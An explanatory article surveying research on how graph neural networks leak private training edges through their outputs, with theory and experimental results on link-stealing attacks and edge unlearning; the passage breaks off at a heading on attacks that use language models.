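# How graph neural networks leak their training edges, and the case for deleting edges on request

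## What a graph neural network is and where a training edge can leak

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the recorded links between pairs of them, called edges. For each node, the GNN computes an output from that node's own data and the data of nearby nodes. Social networks use GNNs to recommend friends, banks have tried them for flagging suspicious accounts, and hospitals have tried them for finding patients who carry resistant bacteria. Since 2020, security researchers have shown that a GNN's outputs can reveal which links its operator holds, even to an outsider who sees only those outputs. More recent research on edge unlearning aims to remove individual edges from a trained model without training a new one.

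In many of these graphs, the link is more sensitive than either of the items it joins. A person's social network account may be public while their friend list is private. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, 2026) describes a recommendation model at the social network VK that runs on 194 million users and 28 billion edges, and *GiGL* (2025) describes one at Snapchat that started from the friendships of recently active users. Payments are another case. The model in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) scores bank accounts on how likely they are to pass on criminal money, using 400 million transactions and 94,063 labelled accounts. Its edges connect rows of the bank's database, and a short chain of edges can link a person to someone they sent money to.

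Hospital graphs record physical contact, or something close to it. *Detection of Patients at Risk of Multidrug-Resistant Enterobacteriaceae Infection* (Gouareb, Bornet and colleagues, 2023) makes each node a patient's stay in a ward. One version of its graph joins two nodes if the patients were in the same ward at the same time, and another joins them if the same nurse or doctor visited both patients on the same day. *AI modeling for outbreak prediction* (Donabauer, Rath and colleagues, 2025) tracks location down to rooms and beds, using about 126,000 recorded movements and other interactions of 8,372 patients. Anyone who recovers an edge from such a graph learns where a patient was and often who was near them.

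Both hospital models do node classification, the task most of the privacy research studies. The operator knows the right label for some nodes and wants the model to predict it for the rest. The usual small test case is Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes and has a list of 1,433 numbers that record which words occur in it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a model on 20 labelled papers per class and had it predict the class of others.

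### The graph convolutional layer

Kipf and Welling's layer became the standard case for later work on attacks. In short notation it is

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W)$$

- $H$ is a table with one row of numbers per node. In the first layer the rows are the nodes' features, so for Cora the table has 2,708 rows and 1,433 columns.
- $\hat{A}$ is a square table built from the edges. It has a non-zero entry wherever two nodes share a link, and along the diagonal, so that each node also keeps some of its own values.
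- $W$ is a table of trainable weights. Every node in the layer uses the same one.
- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- $H'$ is the result, again with one row per node, and serves as $H$ for the next layer.

Multiplying $\hat{A}$ by $H$ is called message passing. Each node's new row becomes a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The weight between linked nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their numbers of links. If a bank account has three links, and one leads to an account with no other links, the weight on that link is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2}$, about 0.35. If the operator removes the link, several entries of $\hat{A}$ change. The link's weight drops to zero, and the first account's weight on its own values rises from 1/4 to 1/3 because it now has fewer neighbours.

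A typical model stacks two layers and ends in a softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into class probabilities. These probabilities are the model's output scores, which many papers call posteriors. After two layers, a node's scores depend on every node within two steps of it. *GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing one directed edge changes only the receiving node in the first layer, and that the change then spreads to that node's neighbours in the next layer.

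Edges enter this calculation through $\hat{A}$, which they make up, and through the weights $W$, because training adjusts $W$ until the scores computed with $\hat{A}$ fit the known labels. No entry of $W$ corresponds to a particular edge, and the size of $W$ does not depend on the number of edges.

### Settings and access

In the transductive setting, the model predicts labels only for nodes in its training graph. Those nodes and their links were present during training, but their labels were missing. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020), the first study of link stealing, describes how a user therefore only has to send a node's identifier. The operator runs the layers over the whole stored graph, including any edge the user might be trying to discover.

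In the inductive setting, the model answers for nodes or entire graphs that were absent from training. This works because $W$ fits any graph whose nodes have the same kind of features. A social network that gains members every day needs this setting, because a transductive model would have to be retrained for each new member. Gouareb and colleagues' model with ward links scored 0.91 in the inductive setting and 0.96 in the transductive one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of network with no links scored 0.89.

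A setting can be called "inductive" regardless of who supplies the links at query time, and this matters for privacy. In *LINKTELLER*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2021) describe a company with two divisions, one holding data on users' behaviour and the other holding the record of who interacts with whom. The first division sends in the features of new users, and the second adds the private links and returns predictions. In *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, by Wu, He and colleagues (2024), the person querying the model has to assemble the neighbourhood from what they know and send it with the query. Both studies call their setting inductive, but the operator's private edges are used to compute the predictions only in *LINKTELLER*.

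Attackers in this literature usually have black-box access, which means they can send queries and read the output scores but can't see the weights or the graph. He et al. give the example of a social network that uses another firm's tool to detect fake accounts and sends that firm some of the scores for debugging. They don't consider white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model, because they say the architecture often contains the graph. That is true if $\hat{A}$ comes with the model, but someone who received only the weight tables would have no list of edges.

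### Inferring an edge, and scoring the attempt

Inferring an edge differs from inferring that a node was in the training set, which researchers call membership inference. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests them as separate attacks. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, uses the example of a health study that samples part of a population. Membership inference would show that a certain person took part, while edge inference would show that two people, perhaps both already known participants, had contact with each other. The remedies differ too, because deleting one edge leaves both people in the training set.

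An attack on edges gives each pair of nodes a score, and the attacker flags the pairs that score above some threshold. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 pairs of accounts, 100 of which are linked, and flags 120 pairs, 80 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are true edges: 80 of 120, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of true edges that the attacker flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The true-positive rate is the same quantity under another name.
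- The false-positive rate is the share of unlinked pairs that the attacker flags by mistake: 40 of 900, or about 0.04.
- AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random true edge above a random non-edge. With an AUC of 0.9, the true edge gets the higher rank in nine of ten such draws, and 0.5 is guessing.

AUC needs no threshold, so He and colleagues chose it as their main measure. But an attacker still has to pick a threshold to act on a result.

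### Three sources of a leak

An outsider can infer an edge from the stored graph, the trained weights, or the remaining data. Removing the edge affects each source differently, so a finding about leakage or deletion is hard to interpret without knowing which source it concerns.

The stored graph is the copy that the operator keeps and uses for message passing whenever the model answers a query. An ordinary neural network no longer needs its training data after training, but a GNN reads its graph again at every query. Sajadmanesh and colleagues point out that private links can leak at that moment even if the weights come from a training procedure with a formal privacy guarantee. Khosla shows how much the output depends on this step. The same trained model gave widely different scores for the same Cora papers when all links were available and when none were. Deletion works well against this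 source of leakage because once the operator removes an edge from the stored graph, no message crosses it from the next query on, and the model doesn't have to be retrained.

The same deletion does not change the trained weights. Any trace the edge left in $W$ during training remains, and removing it takes either retraining or an unlearning method that tries to imitate retraining with less computation. The size of that trace is harder to establish. *GCON* (2024), which proposes a defence, states as background that graph convolutional networks tend to memorise sensitive connections in their parameters. The 2024 study of inductive models by Wu, He and colleagues offers some evidence, because its attacker queries the model with neighbourhoods that lack the edge in question, which rules out the stored graph as the source of the leak. On six datasets, attacks that combined the model's scores with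 ordinary clues about the two nodes beat attacks that used only those clues by 6.5% AUC on average, and by up to 12.5% on the DBLP graph.

That gain shows that the scores help an attacker, but not that the weights store information about the particular edge. The attacker may be benefiting only from how well the model classifies papers. A good classifier reduces 1,433 word counts to a few class probabilities, and two papers that both appear to be about genetic algorithms, for example, are more likely to cite each other whether or not the model was trained on that citation.

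The remaining data, meaning everything left once an edge is deleted, can still make that edge predictable. Two people with the same employer and eleven friends in common probably know each other. Predicting links from such clues is an old technique that needs no GNN, and Wu, He and colleagues used it as their baseline. He and colleagues report an AUC of 0.878 on Citeseer, another citation graph, for an attacker whose only background knowledge was the nodes' attributes. The strength of these clues varies by graph. In Khosla's figures, on average 83% of a Cora paper's neighbours share its label, compared with 25% for Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia articles. When linked nodes resemble each other as much as they do in Cora, a property known as homophily, deleting one edge does almost nothing to hide it. The operator would also have to alter other people's links and attributes.

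Determining whether an edge leaks through the weights or through the remaining data requires a model trained without that edge. In edge unlearning, the forget set is the set of edges whose removal someone has requested. It contains one edge if a user asks a social network to erase one past friendship, and in experiments it is often 5% of the graph's edges. The retrained model is trained from scratch in the same way on the graph without the forget set, so in the user's case its $\hat{A}$ never contained the friendship.

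*Lethe* (D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, uses both. Every model is queried on a graph without the forget set, because leaving those edges in would raise the attack scores regardless of what the weights contain. Any difference in attack scores between the original and the retrained model then points to the weights, and any success against the retrained model comes from the remaining data. On a citation graph of 169,000 papers, an attack that compares the output scores of two nodes reached an AUC of 0.833 against both the original and the retrained model.

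In that test, the attack found no trace of the edges in the weights, and everything it recovered was predictable from the rest of the graph. But the test used only one kind of attack, on edges in well-connected regions, where other paths most easily make up for a missing link. A stronger attack might find a difference. D'Angelo and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model that closely approximates the retrained one and leaks nothing about the forget set. No method can fully meet both demands on this graph, because the retrained model itself scores 0.833 on a test where 0.5 would mean no leak.

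## Theory: why the outputs of linked nodes reveal the link

An attacker who can query a GNN can look for an edge in two ways. They can change one node's features and see which other nodes' scores change, or they can leave the features alone and check whether two nodes have similar scores, as linked nodes are expected to. The first method has much firmer mathematical support, because an exact theorem holds for trained, non-linear models. Results about similarity need stronger assumptions, partly because linked nodes often resemble each other before the model processes them.

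### Influence

In *LINKTELLER*, Wu and colleagues define the influence of node $v$ on node $u$. The attacker queries the model and records $u$'s scores, $p_u$. They then multiply all of $v$'s features by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small number, leave everything else alone, and query again to get $p'_u$. Influence is the size of the change per unit of $\Delta$, as $\Delta$ shrinks towards zero:

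$$I(v \to u) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{\lVert p'_u - p_u \rVert}{|\Delta|}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. With one altered query, the attacker can measure $v$'s influence on every other node.

In a model with a single graph convolutional layer, nodes without a link have zero influence on each other. The proof is short. For node $u$ alone, the layer computes

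$$h'_u = \sigma\Big(\sum_w \hat{A}_{uw}\, x_w W\Big)$$

where $x_w$ is the row of features of node $w$ and the sum runs over all nodes. The features of $v$ appear in only one term, $\hat{A}_{uv}\, x_v W$. If $u$ and $v$ are different nodes with no edge between them, $\hat{A}_{uv}$ is zero, and so is the whole term, whatever $x_v$ contains. Rescaling $x_v$ therefore leaves $h'_u$ exactly as it was. A softmax at the end makes no difference, because it works on each node's row separately.

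Wu and colleagues prove that in a model with $k$ layers, two nodes at least $k+1$ hops apart have no influence on each other, where a hop is one step along a link. After one layer, $u$'s row depends only on nodes within one hop. The second layer combines the rows of $u$'s neighbours, which depend on nodes up to two hops from $u$, and each later layer adds another hop.

The proof holds for any weights $W$, however the model is trained, and for any function $\sigma$ that acts on each node's row separately. Its one real requirement is that nodes exchange values only along links. Some networks violate this by rescaling every node's values by an average over the whole graph. Changing $v$'s features then changes that average, which can change every node's scores.

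### An example on four nodes

Take four nodes in a row, a–b–c–d, with one feature each: 1 for a and 0 for the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the weights and the non-linear function, and let each layer replace a node's value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. Now raise a's feature from 1 to 1.1, which is a rescaling with $\Delta = 0.1$. The outputs change by these amounts:

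| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Two layers | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Two layers, edge a–b removed | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer, b averages three values (a's, its own and c's), so its value changes by a third of the 0.1, or 0.033. Node c is two hops from a, so its value doesn't change yet. In the second layer, b averages changes of 0.050, 0.033 and 0, which gives 0.028, and c changes by a third of b's 0.033, or 0.011. Node d is three hops from a and doesn't change, as the theorem requires for two layers. Dividing the second-layer changes by $\Delta$ shows that a's influence is 0.28 on b and 0.11 on c.

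For the last row, the operator deletes a–b from the stored graph and runs the same averaging rule. Node a now has no neighbours, so it keeps its whole change and no longer influences b. This happens without retraining, and the toy model has no trained weights that could have stored the edge. Influence therefore reveals links in the graph that the operator uses at query time. If the operator added a link to the stored graph after training, an attacker could find it the same way, even though it was never a training edge.

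Deleting an edge does not always reduce the influence to zero. Suppose the graph also had a link between a and c. After two layers, the same change to a would move b by 0.031 with the edge a–b in place and by 0.013 without it. The remaining movement travels through c and would also occur in a graph that never contained a–b, but an attacker who sees it may still guess that a and b are linked.

### What a non-zero influence leaves open

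The theorem lets an attacker discard pairs of nodes that are too far apart, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining pairs are linked. For a one-layer model, Wu and colleagues propose that two nodes are linked if and only if the influence is non-zero. This is a good working rule, but their theorem proves only that non-zero influence implies a link. In the example, b's feature is 0, and multiplying 0 by $1+\Delta$ changes nothing, so b has no measurable influence on a even though they are linked. An attacker who can also add to features can avoid this problem. A ReLU can also hide a link if its input is negative both before and after the change.

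With two or more layers, unlinked nodes can influence each other too, so the attacker has to rank pairs by the strength of that influence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge "no strict guarantee" that linked pairs will rank highest, but they expect this because a trained model tends to favour directly linked nodes when it spreads label information.

The ranking can fail even on a simple graph. In this example, every node has the same feature, and the network has two layers with Kipf and Welling's weighting, again without the trained weights or the non-linear function. An account whose only link is to a hub with 99 links has an influence of about 0.036 on the hub, because the hub's value mixes those of a hundred nodes. Elsewhere in the graph, three accounts form a chain. The two at the ends aren't linked to each other, but the influence between them is 0.167. An attacker who trusted the ranking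 would therefore report a link between the chain's ends before reporting the real link to the hub.

Hubs also weaken the hop theorem. The hub and its 99 neighbours form 4,950 pairs, all within two hops, so for a two-layer model the theorem rules out none of them. Yet only 99 of those pairs are linked if the neighbours aren't linked to each other. The theorem therefore makes the high accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured on real graphs plausible, but doesn't guarantee it.

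### Similarity

Comparing outputs also works on the four-node path. With a's feature at 1, the values after two layers are about 0.42, 0.28, 0.11 and 0. The gaps between linked nodes are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.11, and the smallest gap between unlinked nodes is 0.28. An attacker who ranked the pairs from smallest gap to largest would put all three edges first.

In real graphs, though, homophily can produce the same pattern without any message passing. A calculation with random features isolates the effect of averaging. Suppose each node has a long list of independent random features centred on zero, which carry no information about the links. The model is one layer of plain averaging, and nodes $u$ and $v$ have three links each. The outputs for $u$ and $v$ are then each the average of four lists, the node's own and those of its three neighbours.

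If $u$ and $v$ have a link and no common neighbours, they share two of their four lists, $u$'s own and $v$'s own. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones, so the cosine similarity of their averages is about 2/4, or 0.5. If they have neither a link nor common neighbours, it is about 0. Averaging alone can therefore reveal a link, even in a graph with no homophily.

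Common neighbours also have this effect. Each one adds a list that both nodes share, so two unlinked nodes with two common neighbours also reach 0.5, and with three they reach 0.75. This matters more in denser graphs. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes and about 5 links per node, two nodes have 0.025 common neighbours on average, so a link stands out clearly. With 100 links per node, two nodes have about 10 common neighbours, give or take 3, so the two extra shared lists from a link are hard to distinguish from that variation.

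For some pairs, the distance between outputs carries no information about the link, however the operator trained the model. Suppose two accounts have identical features and the same other neighbours. Whether or not they are linked, swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so a GNN of this kind must give them identical scores, and the distance is zero. Influence can still differ between the two cases. If each account has one other link, to the same third account, and every feature is 1, two layers of plain averaging give an influence of 0.17 without the link and 0.33 with it.

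### Edges within and between predicted classes

Attackers can see which class the model gives each node, and this affects how much the distance between two score lists can tell them. In *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks*, Agbaje and Olufowobi (2026) prove that two nodes with different predicted classes must have scores at least a certain distance apart. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two lists of scores, and let the margin $m(p)$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest score in $p$. Then

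$$\sum_i |p_i - q_i| \;\ge\; m(p) + m(q)$$

To see why, let A be the top class in $p$ and B the top class in $q$. A's score exceeds B's by at least $m(p)$ in $p$, and B's score exceeds A's by at least $m(q)$ in $q$. The two lists must therefore differ by at least $m(p)+m(q)$ on A and B together, and any other classes can only add to the total. For example, the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) have margins of 0.5 and 0.7, and the distance between them is 1.2, the smallest those margins allow.

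The distance has no such floor when both nodes have the same predicted class. If both have a score of 0.97 for that class, the other scores in each list add up to only 0.03, so the distance can't exceed 0.06 whether or not the nodes are linked. Agbaje and Olufowobi prove that a linked pair and an unlinked pair within a class can have distances that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. They conclude that an attacker's error rate for such pairs can approach that of a coin toss.

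The proof shows that the distances for linked and unlinked pairs can overlap, but not how often they do in a real model. It constructs possible lists of scores and assigns links to them freely, with no graph, message passing or training involved. Even when all the distances are small, linked pairs can still be closer than unlinked ones. If every linked pair in a class were 0.001 apart and every unlinked pair 0.002, an attacker would get a perfect AUC.

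Experiments in the same paper suggest that usable information often remains. Agbaje and Olufowobi rescaled the score differences separately for each predicted class, which gave more weight to directions in which scores vary little. On Cora, with a distance based on correlation, this raised the AUC for pairs within a class from 0.747 to 0.862, so part of the difficulty had come from the choice of distance.

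The explanation based on the floor between classes also has a gap. The floor applies to every pair with different predicted classes, linked or not, so it raises the distances in both groups by a similar amount and doesn't separate them. It can even help hide an edge, because an attacker who uses one threshold for all pairs will find the linked pair at 1.2 less suspicious than an unlinked pair at 0.06. Edges between classes become easier to detect only if the edge itself brings the two nodes noticeably closer than unlinked nodes from the same two classes.

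An earlier theorem addresses that effect. In *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) calculated how far adding an edge changes the difference between two nodes' values. They assumed two classes, whose nodes have values scattered around different averages with the same spread, and one layer of plain averaging. Let node $i$ have $d_i$ links, $s_i$ of them to its own class and $o_i$ to the other class. As a share of the gap between the class averages, the expected change is

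$$\text{between classes:}\quad \frac{1+s_i}{(d_i+1)(d_i+2)} + \frac{1+s_j}{(d_j+1)(d_j+2)}$$

$$\text{within a class:}\quad \left|\frac{o_i}{(d_i+1)(d_i+2)} - \frac{o_j}{(d_j+1)(d_j+2)}\right|$$

When an edge joins nodes from different classes, each node takes in a value typical of the other class, so their values move towards each other and the two movements add up. Within a class, the new neighbour's value is already close to the node's own, and the movements partly cancel. If both nodes have four links, three to their own class and one to the other, adding an edge between classes reduces the difference between their values by 8/30, or 27%, of the gap between the class averages. The expected change within a class is zero, but an edge still shifts particular pairs because individual nodes vary around their class average, which the proof leaves out.

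Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a more accurate model, which separates the classes better, should expose its edges more, because the change is proportional to the gap between the class averages. This follows from the formula if the spread within each class stays the same. The formula treats the values entering the layer as fixed, so it describes the effect of adding an edge to the stored graph and leaves out any further change to the weights from training on that edge.

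The results on Cora fit both theories. Using cosine distance, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.926 for pairs of nodes in different classes and 0.697 for pairs in the same class. Agbaje and Olufowobi found 0.895 and 0.699. The attack does worse on most of Cora's edges, because they join papers of the same class. The minority that join papers of different classes are more exposed. If social graphs behave the same way, friendships between people in different groups would be most at risk.

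Some graphs reverse this order. On Credit, a graph that links people with similar traits such as spending patterns, Zhang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.776 within classes and 0.532 between them. The order was also reversed on the large citation graph ogbn-arxiv, with 0.905 within classes and 0.821 between them, and on the chemical dataset COX2 for most distances. The formal theorem is only that the two groups differ, so these results don't refute it. But an operator can't assume that edges within a class are safer without measuring this on their own graph.

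### Recovering whole graphs, and what the weights could hold

Other formal work has focused on recovering an entire graph, often from something other than a GNN's output scores. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm that provably recovers a graph from the output of DeepWalk, an older method that computes a list of numbers for each node by factorising a matrix. The same paper cites a negative result for graphs made up of blocks, such as communities in a social network, where the success of similarity attacks varies with the block a node belongs to. Neither result explains why similarity attacks work against GNNs in practice.

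*Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (2026) precisely defines recovery for graph data that several organisations share to train a model together. Each organisation sends a spectral embedding, which consists of the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from its graph. A family of graphs is $k$-recoverable with error $\varepsilon$ if those $k$ eigenvectors are enough to reconstruct the table of edges of any graph in the family to within that error. Sharing more eigenvectors gives an eavesdropper more information about the graph.

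The definition measures error over the whole graph, so it is a poor guide to the safety of one link. In a graph with 10,000 edges, a relative error of 0.1 still allows about 100 mistakes. An attacker could meet the standard but miss the edge someone cares about, or find that edge without meeting the standard. The result also doesn't carry over directly to a GNN, because a few class probabilities contain only a small part of the information in a graph.

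*Beyond Homophily* (2026) treats this reduction as a chain in which the edges and features determine the network's internal values, and those values alone determine the output scores. The scores therefore can't contain more information about the edges than the internal values do, so an attacker who can inspect the network has at least as much to work with as one who sees only its scores. This argument does not quantify how much edge information reaches the scores, and the paper explicitly does not aim to offer "a complete theory of leakage in GNNs". Leakage has a limit that holds for every attacker only if the operator adds enough random noise to the graph before training.

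There is even less theory about the trained weights. The hop theorem holds for any $W$, so it can't be used to determine what $W$ learned from a particular edge. The theorems about classes don't model training either.

Counting storage space can't rule out memorisation. A two-layer network for Cora with 16 internal values per node, the size that Agbaje and Olufowobi used, has 23,040 weights, or more than 700,000 bits at the usual precision. Listing all of Cora's 5,429 edges takes about 59,000 bits. A network of that size could not store the 28 billion edges of VK's social graph, but it would have room for the one edge that a person asks to have deleted. Experiments with a retrained model can test whether training actually stores that edge.

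## Experiments that compare the model's outputs for two nodes

Most experiments on link stealing test how well the distance between two nodes' output scores predicts a link, without using a retrained model. Later studies still try to beat the attack that He and colleagues introduced in 2020 and published at a security conference in 2021. It works well on many graphs, but it is harder to tell how much of that success depends on the model.

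### The first study and its eight attackers

He and colleagues considered three things an attacker might have besides the scores: the nodes' features, some of the graph's edges, and a different dataset with its own graph. An attacker may or may not have each of these, which gives eight kinds of attacker.

An attacker with none of the three can only compare scores. He and colleagues tried eight ways of measuring the distance between two lists of scores. Correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the lists, worked best. It is 0.03 for the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and 1.36 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Canberra distance, the worst of the eight, divides each difference by the sum of the two scores, so a gap between 0.001 and 0.003 counts as much as one between 0.2 and 0.6. On the citation graph Citeseer, Canberra distance gave an AUC of 0.801,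 against 0.959 for correlation distance.

An attacker who has another dataset, where they know every link, can train their own GNN on it and then train a classifier to tell linked pairs from unlinked ones by the GNN's scores. But datasets can have different numbers of classes. Cora has seven and Citeseer six, so a classifier built for seven scores per node can't take six. He et al. therefore reduced every pair to twelve numbers that don't depend on the number of classes. Eight are the distances, and the other four combine the two nodes' entropies, which measure how evenly each node's probability is spread over the classes. The attacker can then use the classifier on the operator's model without retraining it.

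Someone who already knows part of the operator's graph can train the classifier on the known edges, without transferring anything from another graph, and can use the scores class by class.

Node features allow a different comparison. The attacker trains a reference model, an ordinary neural network that learns from the same features and a few known labels but never receives an edge. If the GNN's scores for two nodes are much closer together than the reference model's scores, message passing may have pulled them together. He and colleagues turned this into a score by subtracting one distance from the other:

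$$d(f(u), f(v)) - d(g(u), g(v))$$

Here $f$ is the operator's GNN, $g$ is the reference model, and $d$ is the distance between two lists of scores. The more negative the result, the more likely the link.

The experiments used three citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and five chemical datasets. On each, He and colleagues trained a two-layer graph convolutional network with 16 internal values per node, using the labels of 10% of the nodes. They took all the linked pairs and an equal number of random unlinked pairs, and tested the attacks on half of these pairs. Attackers who knew part of the graph trained on the other half, so they already knew half of all the edges. He and colleagues report that changing the size of this training set made little difference.

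These are the AUCs on Citeseer, where comparing scores worked best, and on ENZYMES, where it worked worst:

| What the attacker has besides the scores | Citeseer | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| Another dataset | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| Features | 0.878 | chart only |
| Part of the graph | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| Features and another dataset | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| Part of the graph and another dataset | 0.967 | 0.741 |
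| Features and part of the graph | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.698 |

Knowing part of the graph helps an attacker most. With part of the graph and the model's scores, the attack had an AUC between 0.882 and 0.973 on all eight datasets. Adding another dataset made the attack worse, so a real attacker would leave it out. With the extra dataset, the classifier had to rely on signals that both datasets share.

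The figures for transferred classifiers are somewhat optimistic, because they come from whichever practice dataset worked best. An attacker who knows no edges in the target graph couldn't tell which dataset that was. On ENZYMES, practising on the chemical dataset AIDS gave 0.747, but practising on DHFR, also chemical, gave 0.514, which is close to guessing. He and colleagues conclude that datasets from the same field transfer best, which held for the citation graphs and most of the chemical ones.

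To choose a threshold without any known edges, He and colleagues split the distances into two clusters and flagged every pair in the cluster with smaller distances as linked. On Citeseer, precision was 0.788 and recall was 0.991. On ENZYMES, recall was 1.000 but precision was 0.501, and since half the test pairs were linked, the method had flagged nearly every test pair.

Two further checks suggest the attack doesn't depend on fine details of the model. When the operator returned only the two highest scores for each node, the result for the attacker who knew part of the graph fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS. Two other common kinds of GNN leaked about as much as the graph convolutional network on most datasets.

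### What the outputs add to the features

He and colleagues tested four signals for the attacker with features, but they don't say which one produced the 0.878 in the table. It is most likely the distance between the features themselves. It can't be the correlation distance between the GNN's scores, which reached 0.959 on the same graph. The number may also be a mistake, because their clustering method got an F1 score (a blend of precision and recall) of 0.878 on Citeseer. If 0.878 is the AUC for feature distance, then comparing the GNN's scores instead of the nodes' word lists raised AUC by about 0.08 on Citeseer.

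Of the four signals, the distance between two nodes' features worked best on all five chemical datasets and one citation graph. The distance between the GNN's scores for the two nodes worked best on the other two citation graphs. The difference between the GNN and the reference model, the only signal designed to isolate the effect of the edges, didn't come first on any of the eight graphs. An attacker who had the features and could use only one distance would have done better on six graphs without querying the model.

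This doesn't make the scores useless, because combining signals works better than choosing one. He and colleagues also compared their attacks with traditional link prediction, using a classifier that was given half the edges and relied on measures such as the number of common neighbours. Most of their attacks beat it, and on the chemical dataset COX2 all eight did. They concluded from this that GNNs create a more severe privacy risk than link prediction. But their link predictor had no access to the nodes' features, so it was a weak baseline on graphs where features alone predict edges well.

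The earlier results for Cora suggest that class membership explains much of the high scores on some citation graphs. *VertexSerum* (2023) also reports, on three datasets, that attacks do worse on pairs of nodes in the same class, and it proposes a separate AUC for those pairs.

A rough calculation for Cora gives the size of the effect. Suppose an attacker knows only the true class of every paper and ranks pairs of the same class above all others, with ties broken at random. If a share $s$ of linked pairs and a share $t$ of unlinked pairs have the same class, then

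$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + s - t}{2}$$

By Khosla's figure, $s$ is about 0.83 on Cora. If the seven classes were equal in size, $t$ would be 1/7, or about 0.14. The AUC would then be about 0.84, without any information about a particular link. By comparing scores, He and colleagues got 0.929 on Cora, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement over guessing could come from classes alone. The rest has to come from something finer than class, which could be message passing, or papers on the same narrow topic getting similar scores and also citing each other.

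A high AUC in this design therefore shows that the model's outputs correlate with the edges. It can't show that the weights memorised an edge, because the stored graph in He and colleagues' tests still contained every edge the attacker was trying to find. Comparing the model with the reference model can't show this either. The reference model has no edges, so a difference between the two models reflects the combined effect of the tested edge and every other edge in the graph. Testing for memorisation requires a retrained model, as in the benchmark by D'Angelo and colleagues.

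### Inductive models

In the 2024 study of inductive models by Wu, He and colleagues, the attacker supplies the neighbourhood, so the stored graph can't be the source of a leak. In the weakest version of the attack, they send only a node's features. In stronger versions, they also send the links within one or two steps of the node, except the link they are trying to infer.

This attacker knows a lot. Wu, He and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, trained the operator's model on part of one half, and gave the attacker the other half, including its features, links and labels. The attacker trained their own GNN on that half and practised the attack there.

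The study also includes the baselines that the 2020 study lacked, three classifiers that never query the model. One uses the features, one uses clues from the graph such as common neighbours, and one uses both. The table gives AUCs for GraphSAGE, a GNN designed for the inductive setting. The first two columns compare attackers who know none of the links around the target nodes and differ only in whether they have access to the model's scores. The last two columns give the best result in each group on each dataset.

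| | Features, no queries | Features and scores | Best without queries | Best with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.939 |
| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.929 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.813 | 0.892 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.821 | 0.869 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.930 |

For attackers who had no links to send, access to the scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The gain was 0.142 on the citation graph DBLP but only 0.013 on Pubmed, where the scores alone gave 0.768 and the features alone gave 0.876. Among attackers who also knew the neighbourhoods, the gain was smallest on the Amazon graphs, which link products that customers buy together, because counting common neighbours already gave 0.93 there. Wu, He and colleagues also found that the attacks' performance fell less than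 the baselines' on linked pairs with dissimilar features, so the scores help reveal links that an outsider would not expect.

Some of the measured gain may come from weak baselines. The classifier that used both features and graph clues did worse on three datasets than the one that used graph clues alone. On Cora, for example, it scored 0.769 against 0.820. Extra information shouldn't hurt a well-built classifier. Wu, He and colleagues suspect that the large number of features caused one of their own attacks to overfit, and the same problem could have weakened this baseline.

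The baselines also omit a test that would have been easy to run. Before sending any query, the attacker has already trained their own GNN on data from the same source, and they could run it on the target nodes' features and compare the scores it produces. Its training data contains none of the target edges, so anything it revealed would come from general knowledge of the subject. If it did as well as the operator's model, an attacker could get the whole gain in the table without querying the operator's model. This is quite plausible on Cora, DBLP and Pubmed, where an ordinary neural network without links classified nodes almost as accurately as the GNN (0.747 against 0.773 on Cora). On Amazon Photo the gap was much wider, 0.790 against 0.935, so the model clearly learned something from the links. But the gap doesn't show whether it learned about individual links or about the kinds of product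 that go together.

### Attacks that use language models

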